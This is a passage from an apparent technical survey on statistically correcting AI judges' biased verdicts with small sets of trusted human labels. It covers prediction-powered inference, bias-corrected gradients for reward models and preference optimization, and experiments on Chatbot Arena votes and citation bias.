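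The opposite mistake, trusting weights that look harmless, is more dangerous. Weights can look harmless because the items that would have received the largest weights never appeared in the sample. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found this when they reweighted one model's answers to evaluate other models, with GPT-5's scores as the trusted labels. After they stabilised the weights, the effective sample size was above 80% of the actual sample size, but the method ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance.

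They explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error. Take a region that contains a share $\alpha$ of the new model's answers and a share $\beta$ of the old ones. If the labels in that region have a standard deviation of at least $\sigma$, then

$$\text{SE} \ge \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}$$

and the limit is higher still if the two models' answers are distributed differently within the region. With 200 labels, a standard deviation of 0.4 and a region that contains 90% of the new answers, the limit is 2.7 points if the region also contains 90% of the old answers. It is 25 points if the region contains 1% of them. Stabilising the weights can't lower this limit, because it doesn't add any answers to the region.

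The solution is to label different items. Landesberg and Narayan recommend generating fresh answers from each new model, scoring them with the judge, and collecting trusted labels for a small sample of them to check that the average error is still zero. When they tried this on a deliberately unhelpful model, the trusted scores averaged 0.31 lower than the calibrated judge had predicted, so the old correction was invalid. A model still in training would need repeated checks because its answers keep changing.

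### Rare failures

In principle, we can always measure a rare fault by collecting more random labels, but the number needed may be too large to collect. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's outputs has a serious fault that careful reviewers would always recognise. The chance that a random sample of 200 outputs contains no faulty ones is $0.999^{200}$, or 82%.

A developer who finds no faults in 200 outputs can therefore conclude only that the fault rate is below about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. This limit is the value of *p* that solves $(1-p)^{200} = 0.05$. For *n* outputs with no faults, it is approximately 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 labels with no faults, which would cost $15,000 at $5 per label. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would cost $15 million.

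PPI can hide this uncertainty. If the judge flags no faults in 10,000 outputs and people find none in 200, every proxy label and every measured error is zero. The usual formula then gives an estimate and a standard error of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. A developer should then use the calculation above instead of the PPI interval.

Using the judge to choose which outputs people check helps them find faults, but it doesn't rule out others. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, and the judge flags 100 outputs that include 8 of the 10. People who check all 100 will find those 8, far more than they would find in a random sample of the same size. If they also check 100 of the other 9,900 outputs at random, they will probably miss the 2 remaining faults and find nothing. That result is compatible with a fault rate of almost 3% among the 9,900, so the developer can't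 rule out nearly 300 more faults.

Developers can also write inputs designed to provoke the fault. To estimate how often the fault would occur in ordinary use, they must then reweight the results, which requires knowing how likely each input is in practice. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the number of inputs needed depends on how closely the chosen inputs resemble the ones that cause the fault. The approach can therefore save many labels when developers already understand the fault, but the chosen inputs may never trigger a fault whose cause nobody has thought of.

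## Theory: correcting the signal while a model is being trained

At each training step, the developer computes the *gradient* of the loss, which is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly the opposite way. Most training items have no trusted label, so the developer uses a proxy label, called a *pseudo-label*, as the target. If the pseudo-labels have systematic errors, so does the gradient, and training leads to the wrong model.

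A gradient is an average over items, so the correction for averages carries over. Let $\bar g_n$ be the average gradient on the *n* trusted items using their trusted labels, $\bar f_n$ the average on the same items using pseudo-labels, and $\bar f_N$ the average on the *N* other items using pseudo-labels. The corrected gradient is

$$\hat g_\lambda = \bar g_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Suppose a reward model has a single parameter, the number of points it adds to the longer answer in a pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gradient of the loss for one pair is the predicted chance that the longer answer wins minus the outcome (1 if it won, 0 if it lost). The parameter starts at zero, so the prediction is 50%. A judge picks the longer answer in 65% of 10,000 pairs, so the average gradient is 0.50 − 0.65 = −0.15. Training on these verdicts would raise the parameter to 0.62, where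 the model predicts 65%.

On 200 trusted pairs, people pick the longer answer 51% of the time and the judge picks it 66% of the time. The gradient on these pairs is −0.01 with people's labels and −0.16 with the judge's. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected gradient is −0.01 + (−0.15 + 0.16) = 0, so the parameter stays at zero. In a larger model, the method corrects the gradient for each parameter separately. It can therefore remove a bias toward longer answers even when the judge's errors average zero over all answers.

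For fixed parameters, the bracket is zero on average, as in PPI, so the corrected gradient is unbiased for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance. This requires the trusted items and the others to come from the same population.

It also requires that the current parameters do not depend on the trusted labels in use, which stops being true once those labels have influenced an earlier step. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, avoid this problem in their theory by assuming a fresh batch of trusted labels at every step. At 20 labels a step, 1,000 steps would take 20,000 trusted labels. A developer with 200 would have to reuse them after ten steps, and the proof would not cover the steps after that.

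### Three methods that use the corrected gradient

In ordinary *self-training*, a model learns from trusted labels where they exist and from the pseudo-labels of another model, the *teacher*, everywhere else. This is equivalent to giving every item a pseudo-label and then replacing the pseudo-labels on the trusted items. With 200 trusted items and 10,000 others, each replacement changes only one of 10,200 equally weighted terms in the loss, so the teacher's errors on the other items remain.

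Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, instead count each replacement as 1/200, 51 times as much, so the 200 measured errors stand for the errors on the whole dataset. This gives the corrected loss with the doubly robust weight, $\lambda = N/(N+n)$. They prove that in some cases the ordinary loss has a nonzero slope at the best parameters however large both datasets grow, so training moves away from them. The slope of the corrected loss there shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where *d* is the number of parameters, or as $\sqrt{d/(N+n)}$ if the teacher is always right.

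Shoham and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during training. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the trusted gradient across items and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the difference between the trusted and proxy gradients. The weight that minimises their upper bound on the variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{1}{1+n/N}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

so a teacher whose errors have a quarter of the variance of the trusted gradient gets a weight of about 0.8. The developer doesn't know these variances, so after each step the method changes $\lambda$ in the direction that would have made the corrected gradient shorter. This works because the average squared length of an unbiased gradient is the squared length of the true gradient, which doesn't depend on $\lambda$, plus the variance. Shoham and colleagues prove that training converges at the same leading rate as it would with $\lambda^*$, for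 a teacher that stays fixed.

*PPI-SVRG* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the correction with an older method for speeding up training, stochastic variance-reduced gradient descent (SVRG). SVRG occasionally computes the average gradient over the whole labelled dataset and stores the parameters at that point as a snapshot. At each later step it picks one item, takes the item's gradient at the current parameters, subtracts its gradient at the snapshot and adds back the stored average. The snapshot gradient is also a control variate. *PPI-SVRG* replaces the labels in the snapshot terms with predictions, so that the stored average can cover all *N* + *n* items.

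For bowl-shaped losses with a single minimum, the loss provably falls exponentially until it reaches a floor. The floor depends on how much the gradient still varies once the item and its prediction are known. Poor predictions raise the floor but don't slow the approach to it. The result doesn't cover large neural networks, because their losses aren't bowl-shaped. The bound also concerns the loss on the labelled items, so it doesn't show how well the model does on new ones.

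### Why more pseudo-labels stop helping

Let $\sigma_f^2$ be the variance of the proxy gradient across items and *C* its covariance with the trusted gradient, both added up over all parameters. As in tuned PPI, the variance of the corrected gradient is a parabola in $\lambda$. With unlimited pseudo-labels, its lowest point is at $\lambda = C/\sigma_f^2$, which leaves

$$\text{Var}(\hat g_\lambda) = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad S = \sigma^2 - \frac{C^2}{\sigma_f^2}$$

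*S* is the part of the variation in trusted gradients that the proxy gradients don't account for. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a finite number of pseudo-labels, the lowest variance is slightly higher than $S/n$, at $S/n + C^2/((N+n)\sigma_f^2)$.

Suppose *S* and $C^2/\sigma_f^2$ are both 1, and the developer has 50 trusted labels. The variance is 0.0202 with 5,000 pseudo-labels and 0.0200 with 5 million. As when estimating an average, only more trusted labels can reduce the remaining variance, and another 50 would halve it.

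A better judge lowers *S*, and a more elaborate correction can too, since a single $\lambda$ for millions of parameters is crude. In Ao and colleagues' analysis, the ideal correction replaces each proxy gradient with the average trusted gradient among items with the same content and prediction. Even that leaves some variance if people would label the same item differently.

The choice of correction can greatly affect how much noise remains. *Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-Box Feedback* (Zhao, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a model makes several choices and gets one score for all of them. The standard correction minimises the noise from each choice separately. But the choices share parameters, so noise from one can add to noise from another or cancel it. In an example with two yes-or-no choices, the standard correction leaves a variance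 of 3/64, and a small change to it removes the variance entirely without adding bias. Any random noise in the score itself would remain.

### Accepting some bias

All of these corrections are unbiased because they give the trusted gradient full weight. Frankel and colleagues drop the requirement of full weight, which allows some bias. With few trusted labels, a slightly biased gradient may be closer to the true one than an unbiased gradient with a large variance.

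Suppose again that pseudo-labels are unlimited. The developer then has two estimates of the gradient. The average proxy gradient has no variance, but it differs from the true gradient by a bias of size *B*. The corrected gradient has no bias, but its variance is at least *S*/*n*. ABC-Align gives weight *a* to the corrected gradient and 1 − *a* to the proxy gradient. The bias of the mixture is (1 − *a*) times the proxy's bias, so its mean squared error is

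$$(1-a)^2B^2 + a^2\,\frac{S}{n}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives $(1-a)B^2 = aS/n$, so the best weight and the error at that weight are

$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}, \qquad \text{error} = a^*\,\frac{S}{n}$$

With $B^2 = 0.01$ and $S = 1$, the results are:

| Trusted labels | Error of corrected gradient | Error of pseudo-labels alone | Best weight on corrected gradient | Error of mixture |
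|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.33 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.67 | 0.0033 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.91 | 0.0009 |

At 50 labels, correcting fully would be worse than not correcting, and the mixture reduces the error of the corrected gradient by two-thirds. At 1,000 labels, it reduces the error by only 9%. Dorner and colleagues' factor-of-two limit on how many trusted labels a judge can save applies to unbiased estimators, so it doesn't apply to the mixture.

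The developer doesn't know *B* or *S*, and choosing *a* by making the gradient shorter no longer works. A bias that points against the true gradient shortens the total, so the method would favour bias. Frankel and colleagues estimate this effect by comparing two halves of the labelled batch, and subtract it before adjusting the weights.

Frankel and colleagues use a different approach for reinforcement learning, where the model keeps writing new answers and the best weights keep changing. They re-estimate $B^2$ and *S* at each step and put them into the formula, which requires a trusted source that can score new answers each time. A program that checks answers to maths problems can do that, but human annotators would struggle to keep up. The weights also come from the same batch as the gradients they multiply, so the error formula no longer holds exactly. Frankel and colleagues note that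 setting the weights from the previous batch would fix this.

### Estimating the bias from the same few labels

The formula for *a* depends on the bias, which the developer has to estimate from the trusted sample. In the reinforcement-learning version, ABC-Align splits the trusted batch in half and measures the difference between the trusted and proxy gradients in each half. The dot product of the two differences is an unbiased estimate of $B^2$. If it is negative, the method sets it to zero. The weight *a* is then also zero, and the step uses pseudo-labels alone.

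For example, suppose the gradient has a single component, the true bias is 0.1, and the difference between trusted and proxy gradients has a variance of 1 across items. With 50 labels, each half estimates the bias with a standard error of 0.2. If the errors are normally distributed, the two halves give estimates with opposite signs 43% of the time, which makes the method switch the correction off. With 1,000 labels, this happens 2.5% of the time.

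Real gradients have many components, which makes $B^2$ easier to estimate. In the example with 50 labels, the estimate of $B^2$ has a standard deviation of 0.049, about five times the true value of 0.01. If the same variance were spread evenly over 100 independent components, the standard deviation would be 0.005.

Even with a perfect estimate of *B*, the method would accept a bias that is small on average but serious where it occurs. Suppose the judge is right about 98% of answers and wrong about the other 2%, and each error shifts the gradient by 1 in the same direction. Then *B* is 0.02 and $B^2$ is 0.0004. With 50 labels and $S = 1$, the best weight is 0.02, so the method leaves 98% of the bias in place. There is also a 36% chance that the 50 trusted items include none that the judge gets wrong.

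In general, the weight falls below one half when *B* is smaller than $\sqrt{S/n}$, the standard error of the best corrected gradient. A bias that small is also hard to detect with the same trusted labels, so the method is most likely to accept the biases that are hardest to detect.

The argument for accepting them is that correction would do more harm, and for a single step that is true. In the last example, correction would add a variance of 0.02 to remove a squared bias of 0.0004. Over many steps, though, random errors from fresh labels largely cancel out, while a bias pushes the model the same way every time. In Frankel and colleagues' own bounds, with suitably small steps, the contribution of the variance shrinks as training gets longer, but the contribution of the remaining bias doesn't. They describe a variant that removes the bias gradually.

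If the developer reuses a fixed trusted sample, some of its sampling error also persists through training. This error depends on the size of the whole sample, but the formula for a single step uses the batch size. With 1,000 trusted labels and batches of 50, the formula gives a weight of 0.33 using the batch size and 0.91 using the size of the whole sample. After the noise from drawing batches has averaged out, the remaining error is about 0.0046 with the smaller weight and 0.0009 with the larger one. A method based only on the current batch can therefore leave far too much bias uncorrected.

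### Correcting direct preference optimization

The methods above assume that trusted and other items come from the same source. In preference data they often don't, because developers reuse human comparisons of answers that an older model wrote. Xia and colleagues add weights for this to direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model directly to preference pairs. Let $\ell(\pi; Z)$ be the DPO loss of model $\pi$ on a pair with label *Z*, where $Z_i$ is the human label and $\hat Z_i$ the AI judge's label. Their method, *debiased DPO* (DDPO), minimises

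$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{AI pairs}} \ell(\pi;\hat Z_i) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{\text{human pairs}} w_i\big[\ell(\pi;\hat Z_i)-\ell(\pi;Z_i)\big]$$

The judge also labels the human pairs, so the second sum measures how much its errors change the loss. The weight for a pair of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt *x* is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

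where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers and $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ the source of the human-labelled ones. If one answer is three times as likely under the first model as under the second, and the other answer is twice as likely, the pair gets a weight of 6. These weights adjust for different answers to a prompt, but not for a different mix of prompts.

The weights for long answers can be very large. A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens, and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 200 tokens, the ratio for that answer is about 17,000. This is the overlap problem again. A developer who doesn't know $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ must also estimate it.

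Xia and colleagues bound how much reward DDPO loses compared with the best model. Up to a constant, the loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left[\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\;\lVert\hat w-w\rVert\right]$$

Here *v* is the VC index (a measure of how flexible the model class is), $\nu$ is how often the judge disagrees with a human label, $\lVert\hat w-w\rVert$ is the error in the estimated weights, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The bound assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that some model in the class matches the true reward.

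If the judge disagrees with people 10% of the time, the middle term is as small as it would be with ten times as many human labels and no judge. But people also disagree with one another. If 70% of people prefer one of two answers, even the best judge disagrees with a randomly chosen person 30% of the time, so using it is equivalent to having only 3.3 times as many human labels.

The bound also holds only if the starting model gives every answer a probability of at least $\epsilon$. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of one half has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, so the factor $1/\epsilon$ is at least about $10^{60}$. The bound therefore shows how the loss depends on the number of labels and the quality of the judge, but a developer can't use it to work out how many labels are enough.

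Their second method, *debiased identity preference optimization* (DIPO), drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. It maximises the chance that a person would prefer the trained model's answer to one from a reference model, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The judge estimates this chance on newly written answers, and the method subtracts the judge's weighted average error on the human-labelled pairs. The weights now depend on how the human-labelled answers compare with those of the model in training, so they change at every step. They become more extreme as the model moves away from the source of the human-labelled answers, so Xia and colleagues limit them to a fixed range for stability. Their theory assumes that the true weights lie inside that range, and the correction can become biased if they don't.

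DIPO's estimate of this chance is provably *efficient*, meaning that no other well-behaved estimator has a lower variance in large samples. The proof assumes that AI labels far outnumber human ones and that the judge's preference probabilities converge to people's as the samples grow. A judge with a lasting bias violates the second assumption, so the result doesn't cover the case DIPO was designed for. The correction can still remove the bias if the weights are right.

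They also bound how far the trained model's win rate against the reference falls short of the best achievable. Apart from the penalty, the main terms are $\sqrt{v(1/n+1/N)}$ and the product of two errors, one in the judge's probabilities and the other in the estimated source of the human-labelled answers. Because these errors are multiplied, a small error in either limits the effect of the other. Unlike the bound for DDPO, this one has no factor that reduces the need for human labels when the judge is accurate.

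### Why an unbiased loss can still produce a bad model

*Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) gives the standard guarantees that the corrected loss is unbiased and that the parameters minimising it approach the best ones as the data grow. Unbiasedness holds for each set of parameters chosen in advance, but training searches for parameters with a low measured loss, and for some, that loss is low only because of sampling error.

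Suppose a developer compares 1,000 equally good models, and each model's corrected loss has an independent standard error of 0.02. The lowest of the 1,000 measured losses will be about 0.065 too low. Another model whose true loss is 0.03 lower would usually still measure worse than that one. Gradient descent searches over far more than 1,000 possible models. Their errors are correlated, so the problem is less severe than the number suggests, but a more flexible model still has more ways to fit the errors in a small sample. This is why the bounds include the number of parameters or the VC index.

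The corrected loss also has a weakness that ordinary training on human labels doesn't. Let *m* be the model's score for answer A minus its score for answer B. If the judge prefers A and a person prefers B, the loss on the human label is $-\log\sigma(-m)$ and the loss on the judge's label is $-\log\sigma(m)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a trusted pair contributes the difference between them:

$$-\log\sigma(-m)+\log\sigma(m) = m$$

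A trusted pair contributes nothing to the correction when the judge and the person agree on it. If they disagree on 20% of 200 trusted pairs, the whole correction comes from 40 pairs.

On each of those 40 pairs, the model can lower the loss without limit by making *m* more and more negative. The trusted pair's push towards B never fades, whereas in ordinary training on the human label it falls to 2% of its maximum once B leads by 4 points. The judge's labels on similar pairs push the other way and should stop this. That works if the model has to treat similar pairs alike, as the one-parameter model of length does. A model flexible enough to memorise the 40 pairs can keep making *m* more negative on them while still following the judge on everything else. Its corrected loss then falls towards minus infinity, and the judge's bias remains. The same can happen with any positive $\lambda$, and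 DDPO has the same structure, with each push multiplied by the pair's weight.

Developers can limit this by restricting what the model can change. In their main reward-model experiment, Frankel and colleagues train only the final layer, which outputs the score. Developers can also stop training when the loss on separate trusted labels starts to rise. That check has to use the ordinary loss on human labels, and the labels set aside for it can't be used for the correction.

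## Experiments on correcting AI judges

Researchers used to score machine-written text with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases the text shares with a reference. In 2018 Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang proposed correcting these scores with a few human judgments, using essentially the same estimator as tuned PPI. Dorner and colleagues report that the correction was equivalent to having only about 10% more human labels, so 200 labels with it were as informative as about 220 without it. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the metric and the human judgments, which is too weak for any correction to save many labels.

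AI judges ought to do better, because they can recognise a good answer that shares few words with the reference.

### How many labels an AI judge saves

Dorner and colleagues measured the correlation between judges' verdicts and trusted labels on two benchmarks, and used it to calculate the largest efficiency factor each judge could reach with unlimited verdicts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the judge's own answer to each question replaced the answer key. On MT-Bench, which tests how well chatbots follow instructions, GPT-4's choice between two chatbots' answers replaced an expert's choice.

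On MT-Bench, the factor came close to 2 for some of the six chatbots but stayed below it for all of them. On MMLU it was often much lower, and it stayed below 2 for every model except Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than the leading models that judged it. The theorem guarantees the limit of 2 only when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, but in the experiments the limit held more widely, including when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. Earlier studies that used PPI to evaluate language models had found similar savings, with factors rarely above 1.5 and never as high as 2.

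Without correction, the same kind of judge produced misleading rankings. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but when its answers were used instead of the answer key to score the ten models at the top of a public leaderboard in July 2024, the resulting ranking was far from the true one.

Graded verdicts save more labels than yes-or-no verdicts. Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B judge MMLU answers again, using the probability it gave to the evaluated model's answer. Probabilities distinguish confident verdicts from guesses, and using them raised the factor for every model. For Llama 3 70B, which is about 5% less accurate than the judge, the factor rose slightly above 2. It stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which are only slightly weaker.

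These judges date from 2023 and 2024. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* reports error rates for a newer one, GPT-5.2, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. In votes between Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 agreed with 82% of the users who preferred Claude and 64% of those who preferred Gemini, which implies an efficiency factor of about 1.3. In votes between Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, it agreed with 64% of the users who preferred Claude and 50% of those who preferred Qwen, which implies a factor of 1.02. Both factors are rough because the error rates come from only 41 and 49 votes.

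Part of the reason is that users disagree. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of users would prefer one answer and 30% the other, and that each model is the majority's favourite in half of the pairs. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite then has a correlation of only 0.4 with individual votes and a factor of 1.2, and no improvement in the judge could raise either number. Having several people vote on each pair would give a steadier trusted label but cost several times as much.

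To measure a judge's reliability, a developer must pay for some human labels. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces that cost by carefully choosing which items people label. Other AI models first score every item, and the method calculates how well the judge agrees with them over the whole dataset. It then draws 20 random subsets and sends people the one in which this agreement is closest to the overall figure. Across 15 datasets and four measures of reliability, the method's estimates had an average error 18.7% lower than those from random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer human labels for the same accuracy.

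The method works only if subsets that reflect the judge's overall agreement with other models also reflect its overall agreement with people. The chosen items also aren't a simple random sample, so PPI's usual guarantee doesn't hold if a developer reuses the labels on those items to correct an estimate.

### Two corrections on the same kind of votes

*Efficient Inference* also compares several corrections on the Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers took three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes each, and used GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They kept a random 10% of the votes as the trusted sample, hid the rest, and estimated how often users preferred Claude Opus 4. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random samples:

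| Method | Average width of 90% interval | How often it contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | not compared | from 0% to nearly 100% |
| Tuned PPI | 0.27–0.30 | about 90% |
| Plain PPI | 0.35–0.44 | slightly more than 90% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |

A win rate must lie between 0 and 1, so the Rogan-Gladen intervals rule out very little. The judge alone did well in one case, GPT-5.2 on the votes between Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its errors in the two directions happened to cancel. In three of the six cases, the judge-only interval never contained the true rate. A developer without trusted labels couldn't tell the case where the judge did well from the three where it failed.

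The experiment ranks the corrections, but it doesn't show that either judge reduced the number of human labels needed. The usual formula, applied to the 41 to 49 human votes alone, would give 90% intervals 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than those from tuned PPI.

Lee and colleagues, who recommend the Rogan-Gladen correction, tested it on older Chatbot Arena votes for six chatbots. They calibrated it on a random 10% of the votes and repeated the test 100 times. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the raw win rates were biased for all six chatbots. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time.

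The effect on rankings was mixed. This table gives the share of the 100 repetitions in which the estimates put all six chatbots in the right order:

| Judge | Raw verdicts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of votes for calibration | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts were biased, but they usually ranked the chatbots correctly. The correction removed the bias but added noise to each chatbot's score. Some chatbots were only about 6 points apart, while the corrected intervals for GPT-4.1 mini, a related judge, extended 9 to 13 points in either direction. Noise that large often swaps chatbots with adjacent ranks. The correction helped when it had four times as many votes for calibration. A developer who only needs a ranking should therefore check whether the trusted sample is large enough to separate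 the closest models before applying the correction.

Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on these votes. None was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen estimate to beat human labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, where the task was to estimate GPT-4's win rate, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough. When a judge is not accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen estimate, tuned PPI may still reduce the number of human labels needed.

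The two papers recommend different corrections because *Efficient Inference* assumes the trusted sample is random, while Lee and colleagues allow for label shift. Developers often collect trusted labels in advance, so the share of acceptable outputs in the trusted sample may differ from the share in new outputs. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, half of the new outputs were acceptable, while the share in the trusted sample varied from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased across this range, but plain PPI would be off by 10 percentage points at either end.

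Both tests on real votes used random trusted samples, so they met the assumption that favours PPI. The evidence for Rogan-Gladen under a changed mix comes from a simulation that held the judge's error rates fixed. That may not hold in practice, since those rates differed widely between models in Fiedler's measurements on Gemma and Qwen.

The Rogan-Gladen approach also extends to grades. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that grades conference papers on a six-point scale and avoids the extreme grades. Of 1,000 papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept", but the judge gave that grade to about 312. The correction lowered the estimate to about 265 but again added noise, raising the standard error from about 2 papers to about 12.

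### Putting limits on the judge's error rates

A developer who knew the judge's error rates would need far fewer labels. In the running example, where the judge passes 95% of acceptable outputs and 30% of unacceptable ones, tuned PPI has a standard error of 2.1 points. With both rates known exactly, the best estimate would have a standard error of about 0.6 points.

The developer could lose this precision by treating the rates measured on the trusted sample as exact. A random sample of 200 contains only about 40 unacceptable outputs, which determine the false positive rate to within a standard error of about 7 points. An error of that size would put the estimate off by about 2 points however many verdicts the judge gave, which is enough to cancel the gain.

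Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use the trusted labels to calculate a range for each of the judge's error rates, instead of an exact value. Each range has a 75% chance of containing the actual error rate. Their method then finds the true rate and error rates that best fit both the human labels and the judge's verdicts, with the error rates confined to their ranges. Without these limits, the method would be as precise as tuned PPI in large samples. The limits rule out implausible error rates when labels are few, but they introduce some bias when an actual error rate lies outside its range.

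The experiments tested the method on two tasks. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B judged a small model's classifications of toxic comments. In the second, Llama 3.3 70B judged whether replies by Alpaca 7B were unsafe. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of tuned PPI, which is equivalent to having 10% more trusted labels. A version that grouped items by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates for each group did better. Compared with the best alternative, it lowered the error by up to 23% on the first task and 30% on the second. A 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 43% more trusted labels.

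The gains were largest when labels were scarce. However, Shen and colleagues point out that the method uses the same labels to set the ranges and to fit the estimate, and that their theory covers only error rates fixed at a single value, not ranges or this reuse of labels. In both main tests, the judge was also much larger than the model it judged, so the savings may be smaller for a new model that is as capable as its judge.

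### Correcting each verdict

All the methods so far correct an average, but a developer who wants to choose the better of two answers, or train a model on the verdicts, needs each verdict to be right. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method for this, CaLLM, which adjusts the judge's confidence in each verdict.

CaLLM learns to correct a judge's confidence from pairs of answers that people have labelled. Suppose a judge is 80% confident that the first of two answers is better, but people agree with such verdicts only 65% of the time when the first answer comes from a model related to the judge. The confidence should then be 65% in those cases. CaLLM's inputs are the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ in content and style. The developer doesn't have to list the judge's biases in advance, but the summary has to contain enough information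 to predict the judge's errors. Otherwise, the corrected confidence can be right on average but wrong for some groups of pairs.

The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets of human preferences, with Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. They measured calibration error, the gap between the judge's confidence and how often people agree with it, in groups defined by position, length and model family. CaLLM's median reductions in this error were about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Four existing methods that target particular biases, such as averaging the verdicts from both orders of the responses, achieved at most 36%, 22% and 31%. This comparison favours CaLLM, because it learns from human labels and most of the others don't. But CaLLM also did better than methods that use human labels to make one overall adjustment to the judge's confidence.

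Calibration also raised the judge's accuracy by 4.6 points on average. An adjustment changes a verdict only when it moves the judge's confidence past 50%, so the gains came from pairs where the judge had favoured the kind of answer that people usually rejected in similar cases.

CaLLM used many labels to achieve this. It trained on four-fifths of each dataset, from about 570 pairs for the smallest to 59,000 for the largest, so these tests don't show how it would perform with 200 labels. On the largest dataset, accuracy rose from 63% to 69%. On the smallest, a set of MT-Bench comparisons, CaLLM only matched the best of the other methods at 81%, and a calibration error of about 13% remained for position, compared with 3% on the largest. Some of that difference is measurement noise, since the smallest dataset also has few pairs to test on.

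Giving CaLLM each answer's position, relative length and model family reduced the error further, and lowered the remaining length error by 32% on average. The human labels matter because we can't tell from verdicts alone how much of a judge's preference for long answers is bias. One rival method predicts what the judge would choose if both answers were equally long, whereas CaLLM can keep the part of the preference that people share.

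Like PPI, CaLLM depends on an assumption about what stays the same between the labelled items and the new ones. It requires that a given verdict on a given kind of answer is right equally often in both sets. The earlier example of reused labels, in which the true rate had risen from 60% to 80%, shows how much this matters:

| Method | What has to stay the same | Estimate of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
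| Human labels alone | Share of acceptable outputs | 60% |
| Calibrated verdicts | Chance that a passed or failed output is acceptable | 69% |
| Plain PPI | Judge's average error | 73% |
| Rogan-Gladen | Judge's two error rates | 80% |

The second row assumes that the calibration uses only the judge's verdict. Of the outputs the judge passed, 83% were acceptable in the old sample and 93% are acceptable now, so the old calibration is too pessimistic. CaLLM could do better if its summary of the answers captured what had changed. With a fresh random sample, neither assumption is needed.

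### Telling the judge to ignore surface features

Developers often start with a cheaper method, telling the judge in its prompt to ignore features such as length, formatting or citations. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested how well this works for citations. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash pairs of answers and let them choose either answer or declare a tie. The prompts had five levels of strictness, from a plain request for a preference to a version the researchers call "tie-required".

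Citations had a large effect on the judges' verdicts under the plain prompt. In 200 pairs, both answers had the same content, but one also had source names and other signs of evidence. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude 50.9% and DeepSeek 47.2%. Source names alone had a strong effect, and the added length didn't explain the preference.

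Stricter prompts removed the bias. In another set of 100 pairs, the answer with citations was slightly more generic than the one without. GPT-5.5 chose it 50.5% of the time under the plain prompt and never under the strict ones. The judges still told correct answers from incorrect ones at least 93% of the time. A developer who ran only these tests would conclude that the strict prompts worked.

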